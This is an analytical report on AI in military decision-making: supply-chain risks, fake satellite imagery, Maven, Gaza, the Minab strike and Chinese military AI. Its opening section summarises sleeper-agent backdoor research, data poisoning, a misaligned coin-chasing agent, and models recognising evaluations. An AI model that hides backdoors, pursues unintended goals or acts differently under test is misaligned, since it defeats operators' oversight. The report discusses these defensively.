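Most ministries will buy a finished model or adapt a free one, so they also depend on everyone who handled it before them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance on this with agencies from seven other countries, among them the NSA and the NCSC, and updated it in March 2026. It warns that someone may have altered the model's parameters to bias it or plant a backdoor, or hidden malicious code in the file to run when a technician loads it. With hidden code, the model's answers may still be good, and the decision-maker would notice nothing while an intruder explored the network.

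Malicious code in a model file is the easier problem. The Australian guidance recommends file formats that store only the model's numbers and cannot run code, which it says rarely have significant drawbacks. It also advises keeping a register of approved versions, testing each new version before use and checking its digital fingerprint. A matching fingerprint confirms that the file is the one its publisher released, but the publisher's own copy could still have been compromised.

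Altered parameters are much harder to find. In Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then harmfully. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived safety training. Souly and colleagues, who showed that a few poisoned documents can create a backdoor, note that the backdoors in the Anthropic experiment did not come from poisoned documents in the original training text. Neither study created a backdoor with a few documents and also showed that it survived safety training in the same model.

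*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the sleeper agents among its evidence. It argues that national security agencies have so far held back from AI mainly because the models were not good enough, and that trust will become the main limit as models improve. Agencies will want to give a capable model access to more data, to command systems and to the open internet, but they will first need to be sure they can trust it.

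CNAS distinguishes two reasons to distrust a model. An adversary may have compromised it, or it may have learned an objective its developers did not intend, which is called misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right. CNAS suggests that a military system could similarly learn to pursue tactical success without regard for escalation. The two faults can look alike from outside, and many of the same tools detect both. Making a model more capable does not cure misalignment, since a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may become better at finding them.

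Three of CNAS's recommendations would help against deliberate tampering:

- The government should promote cryptographic methods that let a developer prove what went into a model without revealing trade secrets.
- Agencies using AI for sensitive work should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another.
- Testers should run exercises in which a team plays a model that is working against its operators, and see whether the safeguards catch it.

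The exercises look especially useful because they do not depend on finding the fault. They also avoid a problem CNAS describes with ordinary tests, which is that models increasingly recognise them as tests. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor.

Buying from two developers would protect less against poisoned data if both had trained on the same web archive. Proof of what went into a model helps only if the buyer can recognise the poisoned data in the list. NSA's proposal that suppliers certify their data as free from "known compromised data" has the same weakness, since a good backdoor would be unknown. Most of the evidence in *Off Target* also comes from laboratory studies of misalignment, some of them contrived, as CNAS acknowledges. It supports the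 general warning about trust better than any estimate of how often an enemy will succeed.

### Fabricated evidence shown to people

An opponent can also use AI to deceive a person directly, without interfering with any system the person relies on. On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that generated fake satellite images of any place from a typed description. The company withdrew it a day later, after users shared images that appeared to break its rules, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's journalists had easily produced images of fires on Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal, and of floods around the US Capitol. Henk van Ess, a researcher who works with public sources, asked for images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and the tool refused none of his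 requests.

People looking for a weakness ran these trials, and no enemy is known to have used the feature during the one day it was online. The Federation of American Scientists warned in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* that creating a fake image of a missile base on alert would take only a minute.

During Iran's war with the United States and Israel, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. A row of cars was in identical positions in the real image and the fake. Millions of people had seen the fake before researchers identified it. The New York Times counted more than 110 false images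 and videos of the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

If someone gives the launcher detector a fabricated picture of a launcher, it may label the picture correctly, and the analyst will still be wrong about the border. Better AI security would not stop this kind of deception. The defence is to establish where a picture came from. After a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to show that pictures of a burning terminal were false. A government with its own satellites can do the same, though a smaller state may have to buy images or ask an ally for them.

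Invisible watermarks sometimes help. The news agency AFP found Google's watermark in one false image from the war, but a forger can choose a tool that adds no watermark. The NSA recommends content credentials, a tamper-resistant record of a picture's origin and edits, but notes that they cannot show whether the picture is true.

Fakes also make it easier to deny real events. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side in a war cast permanent doubt on documented facts. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments will be more likely to dismiss genuine satellite images as false. A fake can also misrepresent damage that did occur. Iranian media spread fake images of damage to the base in Bahrain, and real images later showed that it had been damaged in a different way. A minister who had learned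 only that the picture was false might have concluded that the base was intact.

The practitioners in the IST survey ranked fabricated intelligence products among the most serious information threats to leaders. The fakes from the Iran war were aimed mainly at the public, and a cabinet would have better means than the public of checking them. But it could still come under pressure to respond to a fabricated attack before its analysts had finished their checks.

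### Which attacks have left the laboratory

| Attack | Reported in use | Shown in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Propaganda in a public web archive; unspecified cases of poisoning | Backdoors from about 250 documents |
| Misleading inputs | Evasion of spam filters and similar software | Stickers on a road sign; Marines avoiding a sensor |
| Hidden instructions | Regular reports from systems that use generative AI | The same weakness in language models generally |
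| Tampering with the model | Malicious files on model-sharing platforms | Backdoors that survive safety training |
| Fabricated evidence for people | False satellite images in the Iran war | Journalists' trials of Google's tool |

Reports of actual manipulation vary in quality. Anyone can compare the false satellite image with the original. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but it describes no case and names no victim. The reports of hidden instructions concern generative AI systems in general and do not show that anyone has misled a commander this way.

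The lack of public reports of backdoors in military systems is weak evidence that there are none. A successful backdoor stays hidden, and a government that found one would have reasons to keep quiet, including the risk that the discovery would worsen a crisis. But an opponent also has easier ways to deceive a detector. Poisoning one takes access, patience and luck, and the attacker may not learn whether it worked until war begins. An inflatable launcher can deceive both the detector and the analyst, and the army that built it can test it by photographing it from the air.

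## Reports from wars and military operations

The best-documented mistakes in real operations happened without enemy tampering. In 2003 American air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft, and in 2026 American missiles hit a school in Iran. In both cases, people who examined the events concluded that staff had trusted a system to do more than it could.

Most other public knowledge about decision support in war concerns the Pentagon's Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews reports on all three up to September 2024, drawing on press investigations, official statements, company claims and academic papers. The researchers, at the University of Southern Denmark, could not verify the accounts themselves and found it hard to tell even what kind of software some systems contain.

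### Project Maven

By 2019, American drones had filmed over 4 million hours of footage of the Middle East, far more than analysts could watch. Thousands of people labelled pictures so that Maven's software could learn to recognise objects in the footage. By the end of 2017, the software was supporting operations against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, now makes the main product, the Maven Smart System.

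The Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, infrared readings and other data on one map. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. Officers then decide what to do. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that American forces relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She said that the system only found possible targets and that people checked its suggestions.

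Published claims about Maven's accuracy differ. In 2024 Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the models his agency used "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Bloomberg reported that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was experimenting with Maven, correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in cloud or snow. Both claims could be true of different models and tasks. But neither includes a false alarm rate, so a commander could not use them to work out how many of the potential targets Maven marks are real.

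A senior American targeting expert told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He described quickly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Whether this is reckless depends on how much review each target received before it reached him. If three analysts had already spent a morning on each one, 45 seconds might be enough for final approval.

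### Ukraine

Volunteers and small companies built much of Ukraine's military software. Kropyva, which a volunteer group began in 2014, runs on a tablet. A scout enters a target's coordinates, and the program sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the ballistic calculations. Between 90 and 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it. GIS Arta also shares enemy positions and assigns missions to guns. Delta, which the defence ministry created with NATO partners, gives commanders a live map of the battlefield.

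These tools may contain little or no AI, and some experts call GIS Arta "traditional software". Their popularity is good evidence that sharing coordinates quickly helps an army, but not that AI can distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

Griselda, which Ukrainian officials describe as AI, collects intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked enemy databases. Information reaches its users 28 seconds after it appears in the system, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, and false reports would reach them just as quickly.

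Palantir also supplies Ukraine with software that combines commercial satellite pictures, heat sensors and drone footage. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said the software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Fedorov confirmed only that Ukrainian forces use such systems to gather data on Russian troops before deciding on attacks. Ukrainian officials credit this kind of data analysis with helping to drive Russian forces back from Kyiv and other cities.

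People approve attacks in principle, but they may have little time to do so. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote a 2024 study of Ukraine by Vitaliy Goncharuk, who puts the time between identifying a target and engaging it at two to five seconds. He warns that the human in the loop can become a "formality". A gunner under fire from the battery he is targeting may still prefer a quick decision to a slower, better one.

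Even less is known about Russia. Its state corporation Rostec claimed in 2023 that the Acacia-E command system could track 2,000 air targets and update their positions every three to ten seconds, but it is unclear whether the army uses it.

### Gaza

Israel used AI to find targets in Gaza before the present war, and officers called the fighting of May 2021 the first AI war. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) struck 15,000 targets in 35 days by its own count, or about 430 a day. An Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time let the army find new targets faster than it could attack them.

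Reports describe three systems. Gospel suggests buildings to attack. Lavender scores each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on their resemblance to known members. Where's Daddy tracks people on the target list, apparently through their phones, and reports when they enter their homes.

Most of the detail comes from +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, which interviewed unnamed Israeli insiders. According to these sources, intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's list for the first two weeks. They stopped when a sample showed 90 percent accuracy, and the army then treated the list almost as an order. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male.

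The IDF rejected this account. It said in June 2024 that Gospel and Lavender are "merely tools" that help analysts compare intelligence sources, and that human analysts always identify the targets. It also says that operational and legal teams examine Gospel's suggestions. Both accounts could be accurate if the IDF is describing the official procedure and the other account describes what tired officers did in practice. Records of how long officers kept each file open would help settle the matter, but the IDF has not published any.

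According to a Guardian headline in April 2024, the AI had identified 37,000 people as Hamas targets. If 90 percent of them were correctly identified, 3,700 people would still be on the list by mistake. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one officer. Checking each for two hours would take 74,000 hours, or a year's work for 37 officers. The time saved helps explain why a headquarters in a hurry would accept 90 percent accuracy.

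The 90 percent figure also applies only to the list as it stood when staff checked it. If commanders wanted more targets and lowered the score needed to put a person on the list, a larger share of the added names would be wrong. Staff could compare names only with other Israeli intelligence, which might contain the same mistakes as Lavender's data.

The army, not the software, decided how many bystanders it would accept killing. According to the +972 sources, the army had previously reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders, but after 7 October it extended it to all suspected members and tolerated many more civilian deaths per strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues therefore attribute the destruction to how people used the systems within these rules, and not to the software's outputs alone. This is persuasive, but the software also contributed, because loose rules and a constant supply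 of targets each make the other more damaging.

| Claim | Figure | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Maven recognises a tank | 60%, or 30% in cloud or snow; people 84% | Bloomberg, on Army experiments |
| US imagery models match people | "meet or exceed" | The agency's director |
| Maven speeds up approvals | 80 an hour instead of 30 | A targeting expert, to Bloomberg |
| Griselda delivers intelligence | 28 seconds | A Ukrainian minister |
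| Palantir's share of targeting in Ukraine | "most" | Palantir's chief executive |
| Lavender's list is accurate | 90% in a sample | Unnamed Israeli insiders |
| Officers check each name | 20 seconds | Unnamed Israeli insiders |
| Israel's rate of attack | 15,000 targets in 35 days | The IDF |

Every figure originally came from an army, a government, a seller or an insider. The speed figures are probably more reliable than the accuracy figures, because an army can easily time its own operations but often cannot find out whom it has killed.

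### How the Army and Navy ran similar machines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, and shows that training and standing orders can change how people use almost the same technology. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can classify each one as friendly, unknown or hostile. In their most automatic modes, both can also fire unless a person stops them. They are older than modern machine learning, but their crews, like users of newer AI systems, must decide when to trust the output.

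The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Crews trained largely through rote drills, and Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them further reason to trust it.

The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, American forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In some of these cases Patriot was not in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the invasion, so almost any aircraft on the radar was friendly and an alert about a hostile one should have aroused suspicion. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon,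 reviewed Patriot's performance and found human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission.

The Navy trained its crews to be more suspicious of their equipment. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the AEGIS combat system is working automatically. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. But the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

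This comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because it covers only a few incidents, fifteen years apart and against different threats, and the Navy's single disaster killed almost a hundred times as many people as the Army's errors. But the crews made different kinds of mistakes. Patriot crews accepted wrong information from the machine, while the Vincennes crew, under attack from Iranian boats, failed to take in correct information. An order to "keep a human in the loop" would not have prevented either kind of mistake, because humans were already in the loop.

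The CSET team recommends that organisations review their rules whenever the technology changes. The Army's default mode made sense against ballistic missiles but was dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying. Staff using a targeting system such as Maven also depend on unwritten assumptions about what the software checks for them, which are harder to review than a printed manual.

### The school in Minab

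On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Other newspapers largely repeat the same Bloomberg reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

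According to these officials, the mistake began with an old record in the main intelligence database, which still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the database that planners used for targeting. Some practitioners in the IST survey had complained of this kind of separation between databases.

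Planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had previously taken hours. Even if 99.5 percent of the files on 1,000 targets are right, five are wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

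Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, the officials said, though it is unclear why. They also said that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams had reviewed the school. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the error.

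Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. An unnamed person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some. If so, the check that staff had imagined was technically possible, but nobody had built it before the strike.

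| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI helped to process information in the war, and people made the final decisions | Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command, on the record |
| American missiles hit the school | UN investigators and unnamed officials; Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September |
| The site had visibly become a school | Commercial satellite images |
| The targeting database was out of date | Unnamed officials, supported by the images |
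| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the planners | Unnamed officials and Bloomberg's earlier reporting |

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target of the Minab strike and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as was a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

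The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete, and in October it still described the investigation as ongoing.

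### Commercial models and the dispute with Anthropic

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that Maven included Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, The Washington Post had reported in March that forces were using Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. These reports do not establish that Claude processed the school's file, because a language model inside a large system may summarise one report but not another. Only the system's logs could show what Claude did with the file.

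Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute just before the war. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered its models too unreliable. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court in March.

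The Pentagon's January strategy had already called for models without restrictions like Anthropic's. The company's argument was partly technical, since a maker may know better than a buyer where its product fails. But neither restriction covered decision support. Maven recommended targets and people approved them, so the Minab strike could have happened the same way even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms.

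### Why the claims are so hard to check

Outsiders can rarely test an army's claim of precision, because armies keep their lists of strikes secret and a strike often destroys the evidence of what was there. Armies also tend to count a target as correctly hit if their own intelligence had identified it as a target. By that standard, the strike on the school in Minab would have counted as a success until someone noticed that children were there.

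Critics' evidence is selective in a different way. People learned about Minab because the building was openly a school and the victims had families and neighbours. A misidentified warehouse might attract no attention. Strikes that officers cancelled because software showed a blue box over a clinic also go unreported. Insiders who talk to journalists can describe what they saw in one office, but they cannot measure how common it was.

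People may disagree about whether a mistake occurred. Skynet, an NSA program, used phone records from Pakistan to score people by how closely they resembled couriers for terrorist groups. It gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to meet militants for his reporting. Critics called this a failure, but others, including the agency, thought the program had worked as designed because his movements matched the pattern. Skynet would pass a test of its pattern-matching here but fail a test of whether it had found a courier.

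Establishing that AI caused a given mistake is harder still, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The old record of the Minab site would have existed without Maven. Suppose that planners using the old method would have caught such an error half the time, and that planners using Maven catch it only a fifth of the time, always in cases where the old method would also have caught it. The strike then goes ahead in 50 percent of cases under the old method and 80 percent with Maven. After a strike with Maven, the chance that the old method would have prevented it is (80 − 50) ÷ 80, or about 38 percent. In this example Maven makes such strikes much more likely, but any particular strike would probably have happened anyway.

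Nobody knows the real percentages, and the order for an overwhelming assault makes the comparison even harder. Without Maven, planners might have prepared fewer targets and never reached the school, or they might have met the same deadline by skipping checks. Former officials cited by Livingstone blamed people for the strike, not the software. That is a fair assignment of responsibility, since people chose the deadline, cut the review teams and approved the target, but it doesn't show whether staff in future operations will check a file less carefully because it came from Maven.

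## What Chinese military writers say holds back their AI

China last fought a major war in 1979, so there are no reports about its military AI like those from Gaza or Minab, and no Chinese equivalent of GAO publishes audits. But Chinese officers, engineers and academics write about AI in professional journals, and some complain about obstacles. The CSET report *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on 59 such articles published between 2020 and 2022.

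The articles discuss the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA divides this into overlapping stages: mechanisation (acquiring modern weapons), informatisation (connecting them with information technology) and "intelligentisation" (adding AI). Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentisation in 2017, but the PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war. The journals are among the few places where outsiders can read Chinese specialists on what does not yet work.

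### How Bresnick chose and read the articles

Bresnick searched CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic publications. An article's title or abstract had to combine "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", or combine "artificial intelligence" with "weapon". He used the titles and abstracts to pick out 130 articles on military AI, then read them in full. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles.

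| Authors of the 59 articles | Articles |
|---|---|
| PLA members, universities and academies | 20 |
| Defence companies and their research institutes | 16 |
| Universities outside the PLA | 12 |
| Unknown or other | 11 |

For each article, Bresnick logged the authors' concerns, the difficulties they expected and any recommendations. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, he also treated a recommendation as a sign of weakness. If an engineer writes that China should build better underwater sensors, Bresnick infers that the present ones are poor. This is often fair, but some of the articles recommend research on quantum computing, which no military has yet mastered.

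None of the search terms concerns command, planning or intelligence analysis, so an article about software that ranks courses of action would have appeared in the sample only if its title or abstract also mentioned weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. The sample therefore probably covers missiles and drones better than decision support, although much of what the writers say applies to both.

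### Distrust, intruders and jammed links

Bresnick thinks the American military faces similar problems with trustworthy AI, cyber security and communications.

Many of the Chinese writers distrust the AI they have. They call it "weak", meaning it can handle narrow tasks with clear limits but cannot reason about abstract ideas or tell fighters from civilians. They also worry that it is brittle and that adversaries could manipulate it. The most frequent complaint in Bresnick's table of their concerns is that nobody can explain how a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, reached its answer.

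Some Chinese military writers predict that soldiers will not trust AI, while others fear automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much. Suppose software on a Chinese destroyer rates a distant ship as 80 percent likely to be an American warship. A captain who sees only that number may ignore a good warning or act on a bad one, because he can't tell whether the software picked up a military radar signal or only measured the ship's length, which a ferry could match.

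Some of these worries may have come from the United States. Bresnick's table cites an article by Zeng Zilin about the American military's use of AI for five of its 20 concerns. Chinese specialists read American documents closely, so their lists of problems would resemble American ones even if the PLA's experience were different.

The writers describe cyber intruders who paralyse networks, alter algorithms or contaminate training data. PLA-affiliated authors cite a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Others raise the danger, which CSET described in 2023, that commanders who cannot rule out an intruder will trust their systems less. Some Chinese writers also think intrusions happen so fast that they could start a war or make one worse.

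Their remedies include "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device each time they request access instead of trusting those already inside, and blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly. Blockchain would protect a radar report once it was entered, but it would not reveal that the radar had detected a decoy.

The writers worry about the capacity of communications links as well as jamming. Drones produce more and more video, and parts of the PLA still depend on old, expensive and fragile data links. Drones and ships often cannot send what they collect to a processing centre in real time. For example, if 20 drones each film at 4 megabits per second and jamming cuts the link to 16 megabits per second, headquarters can watch live video from only four drones.

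Some writers would solve this by making the drones more autonomous. A drone that analyses its own footage and sends only the words "launcher, 90 percent" needs almost no network capacity, but the officer who receives the message has no picture to check. Others would rather improve the network, with 5G or links that reorganise themselves when an enemy destroys one. Neither helps much under water, where long-range links are difficult or impossible, so a commander may have to act on an old report from an underwater drone.

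### Data, sensors, standards and tests

Bresnick thinks the PLA's difficulties with data, sensors, standards and testing may be especially relevant to China.

Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy, discussing naval gunnery, say that some military data exist only on paper and that staff seldom digitise them. Others say the PLA keeps poor track of the data it has. Several writers worry that China has no recent combat data on which to train intelligent weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than war, and simulations take a lot of time and money. Even data from a real battle may be hard to use, because confusion and enemy deception make it difficult to label what each sensor detected.

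In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 later articles, from January 2024 to July 2025, and found the same shortage of data. Both reviews describe similar remedies, such as algorithms that learn from few examples and artificial data to supplement real data. But an engineer who simulates an American air attack to produce artificial data has to guess how the Americans would fly. A model trained on those data learns the engineer's guess, and when a commander asks what the enemy will do, it returns that guess with a probability.

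The strongest complaint about sensors comes from the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association, who writes that China makes many kinds of sensor but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign products. He also expects trade and technology disputes with the United States to prevent Chinese companies from obtaining the most advanced technology. Other writers describe difficulty detecting submarines, sensing on complicated terrain and distinguishing military from civilian ships in crowded waters. A blockade would depend heavily on telling these ships apart.

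Several writers say the PLA also lacks common standards for data, algorithms, and uncrewed boats and submarines. One article describes systems developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Missing standards can create errors even when every sensor works. For example, one fleet might record when it detected a ship, while another records when it sent its report, ten minutes after detecting the ship. A ship moving at 30 knots covers five nautical miles in that time, so software that merges the two records may show the commander two ships.

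The writers agree that testing is essential if soldiers are to trust AI, but they think nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, six types of enemy vehicle and five kinds of jamming make 1,800 combinations, so testing each one 20 times would take 36,000 trials. Tests can also be dangerous and expensive, and specialists do not agree on how to measure a system's "intelligence". Several writers want each part tested alone and then as part of the whole, such as a single drone and then its swarm.

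CSET's one-page summary, *Key Takeaways for "China's Military AI Roadblocks"*, goes further than the report by suggesting that the problems with data and sensors "may be unique to the PLA". This looks too strong, because American practitioners in the IST survey also complained that military organisations keep their data to themselves, and GAO found American officials struggling to decide how to test AI. Bresnick himself says he did not compare the two countries systematically.

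Lack of recent combat and limited access to the best foreign sensors do seem more specific to China. But even the difference in combat experience is smaller than it appears, because the drone footage used to train Maven to recognise objects showed the Middle East, not Chinese destroyers.

### Why the gaps matter for systems warfare

PLA thinkers expect the side whose forces work together best to win future wars, and have built a concept called systems warfare on this idea. An army using it tries to disable the links between an enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons instead of destroying every weapon. For example, it might jam the satellite links used to direct an aircraft carrier's planes. Its own sensors, commanders and weapons must stay connected while the enemy tries to cut their links. PLA writers want AI to combine data and shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

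A missile strike might need a sensor, a communications link, a planning program and a missile. If each independently has a 70 percent chance of working under attack, all four work only 24 percent of the time. Some Chinese writers propose making up for poor sensors by using many of them.

| Equipment | Chance of completing the strike |
|---|---|
| One set | 24% |
| Two sets that cannot share parts | 42% |
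| Two sets in which any part works with any other | 69% |

In this example, making the two sets compatible adds more than buying the second one did, so weak standards could do a lot of damage to systems warfare. Compatibility also creates a risk, because if every unit runs the same software, one successful intrusion could disable both sets.

For the attacking half of the concept, staff must know which enemy links matter, and a model trained on scarce data may choose the wrong ones. It could also choose a link that serves nuclear forces. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a survey of Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons, lists communications shared by conventional and nuclear systems as a source of risk. American leaders might then mistake a strike on an air-defence battery for preparation for a nuclear attack.

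### Fear of accidental war and hope of catching up

Most of the scholars Bresnick cites think AI and related technologies could weaken strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. They fear pre-emptive strikes, arms races and a loss of control over escalation. They also warn that untrustworthy AI could start a war by mistake, kill civilians or fire on its own side.

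Yuan finds similar fears in articles published between 2019 and 2026. Chinese analysts worry that AI shortens the time for decisions, that an intruder could manipulate it, and that neither side can predict what the other's AI will recommend. They also fear that American AI will become good enough at finding Chinese missile launchers and submarines to threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Yuan adds that American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis, but the footnote for this claim reads only "Chinese sources here".

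Despite these fears, the writers in Bresnick's sample generally want China to develop military AI. They call it a "double-edged sword" but also see an unusual chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, described intelligentisation as an opportunity to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a racing driver might in a bend.

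Most of the writers think the United States is ahead. Authors at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. American officials and company leaders warn that China is about to overtake the United States. If experts in each country believe the other is ahead or soon will be, both governments have a reason to field systems before they finish testing them. Bresnick suggests that the two countries discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control, standards for testing military AI, and confidence-building measures.

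How alarmed Chinese specialists appear depends on a researcher's search terms and sources. Bresnick's search terms included "strategic stability" and "deterrence", so he was bound to find scholars who study how wars start. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation in the 16 journals they searched, but many of these are engineering journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an author improving a target-tracking algorithm has no particular reason to discuss nuclear war.

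Wang and colleagues also had access to only the abstracts or summaries of some articles. Authors tend to leave their doubts out of abstracts, which may partly explain the silence on escalation. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether PLA researchers are uninterested in escalation, discuss it in secret journals or leave it to civilians.

### How far the articles can be trusted

A sensor industry executive wrote that Chinese sensors were poor and that the state should therefore fund the companies that make them. He may be right about the quality, and writers on submarines and ground combat also report weak sensors. But he had a financial reason to exaggerate the problem, and officers whose research programmes are up for renewal have a similar incentive.

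Censorship has the opposite effect, because authors avoid criticism that might harm their careers and the state can remove whole articles from the database. Outsiders cannot tell which influence is stronger in a given article, so the complaints are not a reliable measure of how far behind the PLA is.

The articles are unlikely to be meant to fool foreigners. Bresnick points out that they are in Chinese and mainly for other Chinese specialists. A campaign to make the PLA look weak would also mislead the Chinese engineers and officers who read the journals, and it would require many authors at different institutions to cooperate. Deception is a greater risk in official newspapers, whose editors know that foreign governments read them.

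Secrecy is a more serious problem. Only 20 of the 59 articles have authors known to belong to the PLA, and even those authors may not know about the newest systems or be free to discuss them. Secrecy can hide successes as well as failures worse than any the journals describe. Bresnick therefore claims only to describe what the experts perceive, not how much influence they have.

Bresnick also doesn't count how many articles mention each problem, writing only that "some" or "several" scholars raise it. His discussion of training data cites the same 2022 article, by Li Bo-xia and colleagues, six times. He left out the writers' concerns about staff and about how the PLA would use AI in battle. His later article, *China Bets Big on Military AI*, covers some of these and adds that the PLA's centralised decision-making may make it harder to use decision support systems well.

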